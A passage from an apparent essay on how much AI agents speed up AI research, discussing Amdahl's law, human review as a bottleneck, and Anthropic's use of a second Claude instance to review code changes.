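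The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work agents can take over. If AI made Anthropic's research less than twice as fast in August, then either it did less than about half of the work, or it did more but was only modestly faster than people. That is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than one would expect from the code figures. But August was one month in a period of very fast change, and even a doubling of research speed would bring dangerous abilities sooner, whether or not airlines and hospitals had adopted current AI abilities.

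Amdahl's law also assumes that the human part stays the same size. But if people have to check what agents produce, their work grows as the agents get faster. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code that Claude writes, and it already has another copy of Claude review every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website, though that would still be useful help for a human reviewer.
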